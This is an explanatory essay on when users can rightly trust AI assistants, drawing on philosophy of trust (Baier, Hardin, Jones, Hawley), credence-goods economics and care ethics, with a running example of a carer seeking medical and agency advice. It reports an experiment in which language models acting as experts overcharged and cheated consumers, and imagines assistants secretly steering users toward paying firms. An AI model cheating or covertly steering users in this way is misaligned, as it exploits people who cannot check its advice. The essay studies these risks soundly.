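# Warranted Trust in AI Assistants Whose Motives and Competence Users Cannot Check

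## What does it mean to trust an AI assistant, and what can its user not check?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks when asked in ordinary language. Most current assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. People now ask them questions they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or a well-informed friend. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites consumer reports in which 62 to 74 per cent of Gen Z and millennial Americans use such tools to manage their money, though one of the reports comes from a firm that sells an AI budgeting app. These users depend on a system whose workings they cannot see and on companies whose interests they cannot inspect. When they have good reason to do so is a question about trust, and philosophers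 and economists studied versions of it long before AI assistants existed.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that people who trust a capable assistant too little lose its benefits, while people who trust it too much may rely on it where that is unsafe, hand over private information or be manipulated.

Maria looks after her father and has no medical training. She asks an assistant whether he can safely take two of his medicines together, and which home-care agency she should hire. The first question calls for competence, the ability to do the entrusted task well enough, which includes knowing when one can't. It has a factual answer that pharmacists can look up, and a bad answer would most likely be a mistake. If the safe dose depends on kidney results that Maria hasn't mentioned, the assistant could also fail by answering without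 them. The second question needs competence too, since the assistant must know which agencies work in her town and how good they are. But it also calls for good faith, which means acting for Maria's interests as she would recognise them, with no concealed aim that conflicts with them. An assistant without good faith might, for example, list an agency first because the agency paid for that place.

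### Reliance, trust and confidence

To rely on someone or something, such as an alarm clock, is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever the reason. Reliance does not require certainty. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, one need only plan around the supposition that the thing will happen. English speakers often call this trust as well. Faulkner's *Testimony and Trust* gives the examples of trusting that a car will start or that ice will hold one's weight. This predictive sense of the word adds to reliance only a positive belief about the outcome.

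Trust in the fuller sense is reliance that also counts on the other's good faith. Philosophers owe to Annette Baier the point that a failure of trust can be a betrayal, as when a friend sells a secret, while a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner. They disagree about what the truster counts on. Some say it is goodwill, and others say it is a self-interested wish to keep the relationship going. For Katherine Hawley, it is only that the other party has a commitment and will meet it, whatever the motive. Trust also means accepting some risk. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of whether assistants trust their users, uses a definition from organisational research in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, whether or not one can monitor them.

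Confidence is reliance based on outside safeguards such as law, licensing and audit, rather than on beliefs about the other party's motives. Maria may know nothing about the character of the doctor on duty at her father's hospital and still expect decent care, because of what the law and the profession demand of doctors. Manzini and colleagues conclude from such cases that guarantees ought to reduce the need for trust when people cannot form beliefs about the other party's motives and that party may legitimately have competing aims.

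Trust is warranted when the truster's evidence supports it, and well-placed when the person or thing trusted is in fact trustworthy, whatever the evidence. Suppose a nurse Maria knows recommends the assistant, independent testers rate it highly, and the company behind it has publicly promised to take no money from care agencies. If the company has secretly broken that promise, Maria's trust is warranted but not well-placed. Her neighbour trusts a rival product because it has a kind voice. That product is trustworthy, so the neighbour's trust is well-placed but not warranted.

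Writers use these terms differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" for both ideas. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines it causally, so that a user's trust is warranted only if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. The secret deal leaves Maria's trust unwarranted by that test, because the broken promise changed nothing she could notice. Manzini and colleagues grant that what ultimately matters is whether the assistant deserves the trust, but they base their account on the user's evidence because that is all a user has in practice.

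### Why the company matters as well as the system

Manzini and colleagues set four conditions for an assistant to deserve trust. It must be capable of doing its job. It must be aligned with its users, meaning that it serves their interests and keeps to values they accept. Its provider, the company that develops it or offers it to the public, must be competent enough to build those capabilities. The provider must also have the competence, motives and commitments to make the assistant aligned. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), an earlier version of the account, calls the expectation that an assistant is capable "competence trust" and the expectation that it is aligned "alignment trust".

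The conditions on the company matter, even though a single right answer about the medicines serves Maria's father equally well whoever built the system and for whatever reason. Maria cannot tell whether the answer is right, so what she knows about the company is part of her evidence. The company also keeps control of the assistant after she has come to depend on it, and can retrain it, change its instructions or sell places in its recommendations. And somebody has to answer for the consequences. Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine in the full sense, because it has no motives to count on, but the people who run a company do have motives.

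A provider can fail its users on alignment through incompetence or by design. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant whose well-meaning developers trained it further on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses. Its advice sounds convincing but is dangerous. They also imagine an assistant that books a user's holidays. She thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. To Maria the two failures might look the same, since each would reach her as a fluent and friendly recommendation. The paper's emphasis on incompetence is useful because public argument about AI companies dwells on their motives. Manzini and colleagues think that writers on trust often neglect misplaced faith in a developer's skill, and that this problem becomes urgent once assistants serve needs as basic as independent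 living, which is what Maria wants for her father.

### How an assistant's behaviour is set

Maria sees a text box and a reply, but most of what shapes the reply happens out of her sight, beginning with training. The model learns from examples and from signals about which outputs its trainers prefer, so it contains no prewritten answers or list of rules that she could ask to read.

Some companies publish an account of the behaviour they want from their models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does so in its *Model Spec* (2025), a long document of principles and instructions. But in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully match the document, for several reasons. Training may lag behind changes to the text, it can accidentally teach behaviour that the text rules out, and no training process covers every situation that users bring. A model may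 also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in a case unlike those it was trained on. For example, it might have learned to warn about drug combinations when a question sounds anxious, and miss a dangerous pair when the question sounds calm. A user who read the whole document would therefore know how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but not how closely the model she uses matches that description.

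People who don't understand how language models work are not necessarily warier of them. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who did not know or were unsure how the models work rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.35 out of 5 on average, against 3.06 for those who said they understood. This is weak evidence, because the gap is small, the students volunteered and they judged their own understanding.

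An assistant may also have instructions that its user ordinarily never sees. The developer that trains a model may license it to another firm, the deployer, which builds it into an app and writes these standing instructions. OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks its own instructions first, then the deployer's (OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer"), then the user's. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, published in 2024 with the first version of these rules, OpenAI gave the example of a deployer that sets the model up as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil. It wrote that the deployer's message should take precedence when it conflicts with the user's.

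Neither deployers nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid the model from contributing to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking. Truthfulness and objectivity are only defaults, which hold until someone explicitly instructs the model otherwise. OpenAI has promised never to use its own standing instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT. If Maria is using a care-comparison app that another firm has built on the same model, she also needs a similar promise from that firm. Other parts of the product, such as its memory of earlier conversations, also affect what she reads, and the published document does not describe them.

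All of these layers change over time. OpenAI tries to keep its document up to about three months ahead of what its models do. It announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a post about each revision, though anyone can look up the newest text. Companies update the models too. Manzini and colleagues warn that people who know an older version may underestimate what a newer one can do, including any new ability to collect data about them or make payments in their name. If Maria's cousin found the assistant excellent last winter, the cousin may have been using an earlier version.

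### Answers as credence goods

Maria might ignore how the assistant works and judge it by its answers. That approach works for many products. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists petrol as an ordinary good, whose characteristics everybody knows; clothes as a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying; and wine as an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

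Car repair is the usual example of a service that customers cannot fully check. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a driver can tell afterwards whether the car runs, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment, and perhaps not even whether the garage did the work on the bill. The expert can therefore do too little, do too much, or charge for more work than he did. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. This suggests that informed patients avoid unnecessary surgery, although doctors may just be healthier or more reluctant to have operations.

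Maria's questions fit this pattern. If the assistant says the two medicines are safe together and her father feels well the following week, the combination may be safe, he may have been lucky, or harm may be building slowly. If the assistant warns against the combination and he goes without a medicine he needed, she may not notice that error either. She will learn something about the agency from whether its carers turn up, but she won't learn how the agencies missing from the list would have done.

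The theory fits her question about choosing an agency better than her question about the medicines. Dulleck and Kerschbamer study experts who know the right answer and may profit from hiding it, and they explicitly set aside differences in skill. With the medicines, the larger danger is an unintended error, which a remedy for dishonesty, such as removing the adviser's profit from bad advice, would not prevent.

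Erlei tested what happens when a language model plays the expert. In his game a consumer has a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solution is worth 10 to the consumer, who can instead stay away and keep 1.6. Without safeguards, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two prices, *p*. The consumer's expected gain is then ½(10 − *p*) − ½*p*, or 5 − *p*, which is more than 1.6 at any whole-number price up to 3. Standard theory therefore predicts that consumers will accept a price of 3 even though they know the expert will leave a big problem unsolved, which means they reasonably rely on him without trusting him at all.

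The language models did worse than the theory predicted. They set aggressive prices and consistently cheated. When models played both sides and experts bore no liability, no deal succeeded. Without liability, human consumers were also less willing to approach a model than a human expert in most versions of the game. A one-round game with stated payoffs is weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant misleads people like Maria. Erlei's test of delegation is more informative. Human experts could hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective, and many chose the joint gain of both sides over their own profit. When consumers could see the choice, those experts won the customers and the market outperformed one with humans alone, but the improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden. The objectives shown in the game were the ones the models actually followed, whereas a company's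 statement about its own product may be neither binding nor verifiable. Erlei allows that regulation may be necessary to make such statements credible.

The bill can also be hard to verify. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) treats paid access to language models as a credence good. It finds that providers have significant incentives to exploit what customers cannot verify, and that smaller providers have less reputation to lose.

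### What nobody can check, and what somebody else can

Maria would like to know some things that nobody can find out. No test can show that an opaque system will answer well in every new case, and Manzini and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain whatever evidence developers supply. Nor can anyone find out how her father would have fared with the agency she did not hire. She can only accept the risk that comes with these unknowns or choose not to rely on the assistant.

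She could check a good deal more herself by reading the leaflets in both medicine packets and ringing six agencies and some of the families they serve. *Alignment Debt* (2025) counts this checking among the hidden work of making AI usable, and measures it by whether people verify answers at all and how many sources they consult when they do. Checking takes time and concentration, and someone caring for a parent has little of either. Checking every answer would also remove most of the point of asking. Asking a second assistant is easier, but the two may have learned the same mistake from the same texts.

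Maria cannot check some other facts that someone else easily could. Whether a service is a credence good depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to judge whether a treatment is necessary. A pharmacist could probably settle the question about the medicines in a few minutes. Institutions can also spare the buyer from having to judge. Where doctors and pharmacies are separate, those who prescribe drugs do not profit from selling them. Chambers of commerce publish standard working times that a driver can compare with her bill.

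Much of what Maria cannot see about the company is of this kind. Manzini and colleagues look for the evidence in the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside governance. An auditor with access could read the deployer's standing instructions or compare the assistant's answers before and after an update. If a home-care agency paid the company behind the app, the payment would show up in the company's accounts, but Maria could use the app for years without suspecting it.

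## When is it reasonable to trust someone who has power over you?

Suppose Maria hires one of the agencies. Every morning a carer lets herself into the flat where Maria's father lives, washes him, gives him his tablets and judges whether she can safely leave him alone. Maria is at work and sees none of this. Her father could not stop the carer from handling him roughly or taking his money, and he might not remember it by the evening.

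When Baier published *Trust and Antitrust* in 1986, philosophers had written little about trusting people who have power over us. She observed that many of them had studied cooperation, but hardly any had asked whom one should trust, in what way and why. She distinguished between sensible trust and morally decent trust, because she thought people could sensibly trust each other within a morally rotten relationship.

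### Letting someone close enough to do harm

Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will" or lack of good will. Maria's father trusts his carer if he accepts that she could hurt him but does not expect her to. He can trust her without having decided to, or even noticing that he does. Baier thinks his trust is reasonable if he has good grounds for confidence in her good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference.

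The weaker half of that condition suits strangers in a library, who judge one another on little more than a glance. It is less convincing when a carer is alone with a man who forgets things, since she might behave badly without leaving any sign.

People accept such risks because nobody can look after their health, children and reputation entirely alone, and anyone they let help could also do harm. Baier therefore describes trust as a relation with three terms, in which A trusts B with some valued thing, C. Maria trusts the carer with her father's safety and comfort. Naming C matters because most trust has limits. Maria can trust the carer with her father's breakfast without handing over his bank card.

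Someone trusted to look after something needs discretionary power, the freedom to decide how to go about it. Even a trivial errand requires some. A child sent to post a letter may find that the police have sealed the postbox for a presidential inauguration, and his parent then counts on him to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge. A plumber needs more discretion, because a householder would have to be a competent plumber herself to list all the right steps.

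The same freedom lets B hide harm. If Maria's father has had no lunch, the carer can explain that he wasn't hungry and she didn't like to press him. A conscientious carer might have made the same decision, so Maria can learn very little from the missed meal. Baier thinks this is the special danger of trust. Someone who acts carelessly or maliciously can pass the result off as an honest judgement, keep the truster's confidence and do more harm later. Baier also doubts that trust lasts long unless the truster shows some tact and some readiness to forgive mistakes, and a clever abuser can exploit both. Maria could reduce the danger by giving the carer a strict checklist, but then the carer would have no room to respond if her father seemed confused in a new way one morning.

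Good will is not enough either. Baier imagines a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. He means well, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because the parents trusted him to look after their child, not to redecorate. She makes the same point about strangers in a library. A man would be grateful to a reader who shoved him out of the way of falling books, but he would object if she seized him from behind to teach him to be more careful, because he had trusted the people around him with his peace and safety and had not asked anyone to improve his habits. A carer who throws out an old man's cigarettes for the sake of his lungs overreaches in the same way. She acts for his benefit, but not in good faith, if good faith means serving his interests as he would recognise them.

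### Why Baier begins with infants

Modern moral philosophers had mostly discussed trust in terms of contracts and promises. A contract suits adults who barely know each other. It sets out what each owes and lets an injured party claim damages, so neither has to be very vulnerable. Baier regards this as a limiting case of trust, in which people take small risks for the sake of lesser goods, and she thinks it is a poor model for other kinds of trust.

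Contracts work best between people with roughly equal power to enforce them. For much of history, a wife's property and work became her husband's on marriage, which left her little to bargain with. Slaves and young children had no more bargaining power. People can also write terms only for the dangers they have thought of. Someone letting in the municipal plumber would not think to make him promise not to plant explosives in the drains. Keeping an agreement well also takes judgement. Baier would accept no more promises from a friend who left his suddenly sick mother alone to keep a promise to help with a house move.

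An infant cannot choose his parents, state his terms or punish a breach, as a contract requires, yet he accepts the milk he is given. Baier infers that some trust must be innate. Trust is much easier to maintain than to start, so if people began life in complete distrust, it would be hard to see how they ever came to trust anyone. She cites no research on infants and offers this only as a plausible supposition, but her case against contracts does not depend on it. Parents have duties to their children that the children never bargained for, and a parent who knew that he or the child would die within ten years would owe just as much care in the meantime.

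Baier says the best reason an older child can have for trusting her parents is that they share a good with her. If they love her, her health is part of what they want for themselves, so they could not damage it without harming themselves. Love is the best sign of a shared good but not the only one. A girl who suspects that her parents prefer her brother may still know that they want her to be healthy and successful, if only out of pride or a wish to carry on the family name. Parents and child may disagree about how to look after the good they share, but she has no reason to suspect them of ill will.

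This kind of confidence is especially useful to a weaker party. When both parties care about the same thing, the stronger one has a reason to behave well even if nobody is watching and the weaker one has no power to punish. The weaker party still has to know how much they share. A daughter whose parents care mainly about the family name can safely leave her schooling to them, but perhaps not her choice of husband.

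### The husband, the wife and the expressibility test

Baier's main example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. His trust is sensible, even if he doesn't understand or approve of everything she does, as long as he has reason to think she is looking after the good he wants looked after. If he suspects her of raising the daughters to overthrow patriarchs and the sons to reject his values, his trust suffers even if she loves the children. This is because he thinks her aims conflict with his and that she would sacrifice his concerns to her own.

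A husband may sensibly go on trusting his wife even if she wishes to defy him. If she would lose her home and her children when he found out, her wish to keep them may outweigh her wish to defy him, and he can trust her while watching her more closely. If he concludes that only fear restrains her, he no longer trusts her but is relying on a threat. He would then be wise to cut her discretion to almost nothing, since she would use any freedom to work against him. The wife can reason in the same way. She does well to keep his trust as long as his anger could harm something she cares about, whether that is their affection for each other or her physical safety.

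A marriage can last, and both partners can act sensibly within it, while each suspects the other would do harm given the chance. It may last only because he can punish her or because she hides things well. Baier thinks something is morally rotten in such a marriage, however prudent the partners are. She tentatively proposes that a decent trust relationship need not depend on successful threats or successful concealment.

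Baier proposes a more general test, the expressibility test, by which a relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of the reliance. Suppose a husband relies on his wife's fear of him, or on her being too dim to see that he exploits her. If she has normal pride and finds this out, she will start to cure herself of the fear or the dimness. Similarly, if he discovers that she relies on charming him into forgiveness, he will become harder to charm. Love, concern for a shared good and professional pride usually survive such knowledge and may even grow stronger.

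Baier remembers postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who told her the news in her post as they handed it over. Because they took an interest in her affairs, they also knew when she had moved and delivered to the new address without instructions. She does not apply her test to them, but they would pass it. She relied on their friendly interest and their pride in getting the post to people, and they would hardly have taken less trouble if they had learned this. They relied on her tolerance of their curiosity, which they did not hide. A postman who secretly steamed open sealed letters would fail the test, because he would be relying on her not knowing what he did.

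In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust* (1991), Baier describes firms that exploit their workers behind a show of fatherly concern and a cosy family atmosphere. An owner might remember every birthday, pay a fifth less than his competitors, and rely on his staff to feel too grateful to compare wages. If they learned that he was counting on this, their gratitude would probably turn to anger. Until then their trust may be sincere and pleasant, and Baier warns that friendliness can keep people from noticing exploitation for a long time.

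She allows some exceptions. People may properly count on fear to help keep their neighbours from open crime, and intelligence officers may count on the public not knowing what they know. She also assumes that most people have enough self-respect to resent certain kinds of reliance. If they do not, she concedes, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test". A wife who learned that her husband counted on her servility, and felt no resentment, would stay servile and the marriage would pass. This is a serious weakness, because years under someone else's power can wear away the self-respect the test depends on.

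### What the test leaves out

Baier worried that the test covers only two people at a time. What Maria can expect of the carer also depends on the agency that employs her and on the neighbours who might hear a shout. The test fits relationships of moderate length, but Baier found it of little help with brief encounters in a library or with trust between generations that never meet. Infants cannot apply the test, but this troubled her less because the trust between an infant and a good parent could pass it in principle.

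Baier also thinks the test could damage sound relationships. "Trust is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots," she writes. If Maria asks the carer what keeps her from stealing, an honest carer may take offence and look for another job. Baier therefore suggests that people use the test only where some distrust already exists, though she admits this is a risky bet that the arrangements they live under are just. The staff of the friendly firm feel no distrust, so on her advice they would never use the test.

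A reader for the journal objected that the test brings back the contractual thinking Baier had rejected, because it judges a relationship by what the parties could state openly. Baier replied that a contract makes the services explicit, whereas her test lets them stay vague. Each person's reliance on the other's state of mind, such as love, fear or ignorance, has to survive being made open, and contracts do not list those states. She also does not assume that the parties are equal, act from self-interest or entered the relationship by choice. She grants that she has generalised one part of contractarian morality, the rule that fraud and duress make a contract invalid. Her reply meets the objection as stated, but it does not explain why reliance on fear is wrong when the frightened person has come to accept it.

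Adrian Piper, a philosopher who defends the Kantian and contractarian tradition against Baier, discusses Baier's later book *Moral Prejudices* in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* and accepts much of it. Even in professional life and in the market, Piper writes, Baier's model of unequal family ties fits people's lives much better than the model of a contract does. But she thinks Baier answers only a tactical question, how to protect oneself among people who may be corrupt. Baier does not say what people would have to do for one another so that nobody needed such protection.

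Piper answers that they owe one another tolerance, compassion and respect. People can then admit their weaknesses without shame, which makes trust easier. Maria's father will tell the carer that he has wet the bed if she has never humiliated him over it, and she can help him only if he tells her.

Piper also argues that nobody can explain what is wrong with abuses of unequal power without the ideas of rights, freedom and equality. The case of the servile wife supports this claim, because her marriage passes Baier's test, but anyone who thinks the wife has rights can say that her husband wrongs her whether or not she minds. Piper reports that Baier, in her later essays, recommended giving more power to the vulnerable and providing a place where people can bring grievances, and noted that the powerful can bind themselves by a contract or a solemn vow. These remedies seem to apply the idea of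 equality that Piper says Baier needs.

### Interest, responsiveness and commitment

A weaker party who follows Baier has to judge whether the stronger party has good will towards them. Other philosophers and political scientists would tell the weaker party to look for different evidence.

The political scientist Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that we trust people because they value continuing their relationship with us and so have their own reasons to take our interests into account (quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). He calls this "encapsulated interest". On this view, Maria's father would have to find out whether the carer wants to go on working for him and what she would lose if he stopped employing her. He would not need to know whether she is fond of him.

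For Baier, customers who count only on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep poison out of the food are relying on him without trusting him. The arrangement could still pass her test, because a shopkeeper who learns that his customers count on his wish to keep their business has as much reason to keep it as before.

Unequal power weakens encapsulated interest. If the carer has a long waiting list and Maria's father can find nobody else, she loses nothing by neglecting him, although she may still care about her reputation with other families. The political scientist Henry Farrell considers the extreme case in First of the Month's *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness*. A ruler with absolute power can break any promise with impunity, so he has no incentive to be trustworthy and nobody has reason to believe him. He also has little occasion to trust others. Farrell (2004), in *Trust,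 Distrust, and Power*, cites Hardin's example of someone who holds a gun to another person's head. The gunman is so certain what his victim will do that the question of trust does not arise.

Parents are a difficult case for this argument, since they have nearly absolute power over an infant and most of them do not abuse it. Hardin's account can cover them if love counts as a reason for valuing the relationship. But then the weaker party must again judge whether the stronger one loves her, which is close to Baier's view.

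In *Trust as an Affective Attitude* (1996), Karen Jones keeps Baier's idea of good will and adds that the truster expects the other person to be moved to act well by the thought that someone is counting on them. In later work, Jones describes trustworthy people as those who treat others' dependence on them as a reason to act. Maria's father would therefore need to know how the carer responds when she realises that he needs her. He would learn little about this from a week of punctual visits in June, and more if she walked over in the snow because she knew he could not reach the kettle.

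Inequality is less of a problem for responsiveness than for encapsulated interest, because greater need can be a stronger reason to help. But swindlers also notice need, and the father may not learn which sort of person he has let in until after he has depended on her. Responsiveness can also be too demanding for the stronger party. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that people who have deliberately or carelessly led others to form expectations of them should take steps to prevent any resulting loss. She points out that living by this principle would mean noticing everything that others are coming to rely on in us. A carer with twelve clients could not keep doing that for long.

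On Katherine Hawley's account in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), the weaker party should look at commitments instead of motives. A commitment may come with a job or role without being stated. Someone who depends on a carer, for example, has to know what the carer has undertaken to do, whether she has the skill and time to do it, and whether she usually keeps her commitments.

He can check much of this against a care plan and a record of visits before he depends on her. People can also argue about commitments openly. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) favours a commitment account of political trust, which it says relies on public norms that citizens can contest. But the stronger party often decides how much to promise. An agency that commits to fifteen-minute visits and always keeps to them is trustworthy about its visits on Hawley's account, even if an old man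 needs forty minutes to wash and eat. Baier's example is Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*. He broke no agreement, but she still thinks him untrustworthy because he insisted on the letter of one when decency required him to let it go.

### When distrust is reasonable

Baier put "antitrust" in her title because she did not think that trust is always good; members of a death squad, for example, may trust one another completely. She writes that women, proletarians and ex-slaves "cannot ignore the virtues of watchful distrust". Where a whole system is unjust, people at the bottom may be unwise to entrust anything to those whose position gives them opposing interests. But they usually have to leave what they value within reach of the powerful, so they act as if they trusted them while feeling a proper distrust. An outsider could easily mistake this behaviour for trust. Showing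 distrust in such conditions may take courage, and Baier thinks that betraying an oppressor's trust can be praiseworthy.

A person can lack trust in someone without distrusting them. Jason D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, explains that distrust typically comes with insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear, and that there is a "wait and see" attitude between trust and distrust. Maria can take that attitude in the carer's first week, perhaps by coming home early on a couple of days, but someone who needs an operation tonight doesn't have time to wait and see.

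In *Distrust, Privilege, and the Quest for Invulnerability*, on the Blog of the APA, Hale Demir-Doğuoğlu argues that distrust "from the bottom" is a justified reaction to a history of subjugation and can help protect oppressed communities against tyranny. She rejects the view, common in public discussion, that distrust is a defect in the people who feel it. She cites the philosopher Yolonda Wilson, who objects to asking why Black people don't trust the American healthcare system, because the question implies that something is wrong with them and not with the conditions in which they live. Distrust "from the top", she argues, protects people who already have power, as when men disbelieve women's reports of sexual assault to shield the standing of men as a group.

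The essay explains why a community may be right to distrust an institution, but it gives a patient no way to tell whether her own doctor deserves that distrust. Her caution may also lead her to miss a treatment she needs. Baier's three-term account helps with this problem. She thinks total oppositions of interest are rare, and that people can often trust someone in some respects even when their interests partly conflict. A woman whose mother was mistreated at a hospital might let its surgeon set her broken arm but refuse to sign any further consent form until her sister had read it.

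## What do care ethicists ask of those on whom others depend?

Baier asked when a weaker party can decently trust a stronger one. Care ethicists study the same unequal relationships, but they ask what the stronger party owes to someone who depends on her. The weaker party can also use their answers to know what to look for in the stronger one.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, care ethics emerged as a distinct moral theory in the mid-1980s, mainly through the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. Both accused traditional moral philosophy of male bias. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett, 2023) quotes Stephanie Collins's survey of claims that care ethicists tend to share. Care ethicists tend to derive responsibilities from relationships between particular people rather than from abstract rules, and to think morality demands lasting patterns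 of behaviour as well as single good acts.

### Duties to people who depend on us

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that when one person's interests depend on what another does, the other person has a special responsibility to protect those interests, which grows with the difference that person can make. On this view, the carer owes Maria's father her help because he is vulnerable, rather than because she signed a contract. This would explain why Maria has duties to her father although she never agreed to any.

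Goodin also says that one party can exploit another's dependence only if the two have unequal power, the weaker party needs what the stronger one supplies, the weaker party can't get it elsewhere, and the stronger party is free to withhold it. Removing any one of these conditions protects the weaker party. Maria's father would be safer if he had a second agency to call, or if a law stopped the first from dropping him at will.

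Since Goodin's principle does not require affection, it can apply to a company. *Who cares!?*, an essay from 4TU, an alliance of Dutch technical universities, argues that people who depend on technology also depend on whoever designs it. Its example is a tourist whose train to the airport has been cancelled and whose phone is almost flat. Critics have accused the ride-hailing company Uber of charging more when a rider's battery is low. Whether or not they are right, an app could do this only if somebody programmed it to.

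A duty based on vulnerability, like Jones's responsiveness, may be too demanding for a carer with many clients. A provider has less of an excuse because, although it can't attend to each user either, it can take a precaution once for all of them, such as training the assistant to ask about kidney disease before discussing doses.

Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, wrote *Love's Labor* (1999) about "dependency work", the work of looking after people who cannot look after themselves. She objects to domination, which means using power over someone against their interests and for no legitimate purpose, but she accepts that the carer has greater power, since no arrangement could remove it. A carer who decides when an old man takes his sleeping tablet has power over him, and she dominates him if she gives it to him at six so that she can have a quiet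 evening. People who receive care can also dominate their carers, for instance by treating them as servants.

Kittay is just as concerned about the carer. Someone who spends her days meeting another person's needs has less time to earn a living, so she comes to depend on a partner, an employer or the state. Kittay argues that society owes support to everyone who does dependency work. She calls this *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. This matters for trust because a tired carer will miss things even if she has good intentions. Maria is a carer herself, and an assistant that saved her an evening of phone calls could be part of the support she needs.

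### From noticing a need to checking that someone has met it

The political scientist Joan Tronto gives the most detailed account of what good care involves. She and Berenice Fisher define care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. The definition is broad enough to include brain surgery and cleaning a car. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) divides care into four phases and links each to a virtue.

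"Caring about" means noticing a need, which takes attentiveness. This can be difficult even in simple cases, since a crying baby may want a bottle or only want to be held. "Caring for" means accepting responsibility for doing something about the need. People who walk past a homeless man and think somebody ought to help have noticed his need but not taken responsibility for it. "Caregiving" is the work itself, which takes competence. "Care-receiving" is the response of the person cared for, and it takes responsiveness from the carer, who has to find out whether the care worked. A patient in a coma can't say whether it helped, so someone has to check. Checking often reveals a new need, and the process starts over.

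Different people often handle different phases of care, and care can fail where one phase meets the next. An official who has never met Maria's father may decide how many visits he gets, and the carer then has to fit his wash and breakfast into those visits. Bennett reads Tronto as judging care by how well the phases fit together, rather than by success in any one of them.

In *Caring Democracy* (2013), Tronto added a fifth phase, "caring with", in which a society meets people's needs in ways consistent with justice, equality and freedom for all. *Civic AI*, a page from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, associates this phase with trust, communication and respect. On this view, care builds trust over time. People who have seen their neighbours looked after, and have helped to look after them, can expect that somebody will do the same for them. They trust a person and also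 the wider arrangement, which includes the agency, neighbours and taxpayers that Baier's two-person test leaves out.

### Must the person cared for recognise the care?

Noddings holds that one person cares for another only if the other recognises it as care. The recognition may be as slight as a glow of well-being or new energy for a project. The carer learns from it how she is doing and finds the strength to continue. Noddings observes that mothers become worn down when their infants cannot respond normally. *Feminist Ethics*, a textbook chapter, similarly describes a parent responding to a crying infant. The parent first shares the baby's feeling that something is wrong, then comforts the baby, and only afterwards begins to work out what the matter is.

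Kittay agrees with Noddings and compares caring to curing. A doctor can treat a patient without curing him, and someone can try hard to care without yet having cared. Kittay imagines a person who waters a plant with a clear liquid that turns out to be vinegar. The plant dies, and the watering was not care, despite the good intention. Kittay adds that when the one being cared for is a person, that person must also accept the attention as care.

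Bennett thinks that recognition matters but is not necessary. Doctors can cure a comatose patient of pneumonia without his knowing it. A recipient may also feign gratitude to spare the carer's feelings, and the carer may have no way to tell. Bennett's main objection is that Noddings and Kittay leave no room for care that is real but mediocre. Bennett wants care ethicists to speak of degrees of care.

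The dispute matters to Maria because much of what a provider learns about her comes from her response. If she thanks the assistant for its advice about the tablets, her thanks are good evidence that the advice was clear and kind, but poor evidence that it was right. Noddings would not treat them as proof of care either, because her theory also requires the carer to care. A company that simply counted satisfied users would be applying only the half of Noddings's condition that is easier to measure.

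### When help leaves someone more exposed

A person can also be grateful for help that is harming her. *Vulnerability, Insecurity and the Pathologies of Trust and Distrust* (Mackenzie, 2020) distinguishes three sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as living alone. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, from injustices that society could remedy, and sometimes from attempts to help. Mackenzie's example is a teenager who flees sexual abuse at home for a shelter, where she meets more violence or becomes addicted to drugs.

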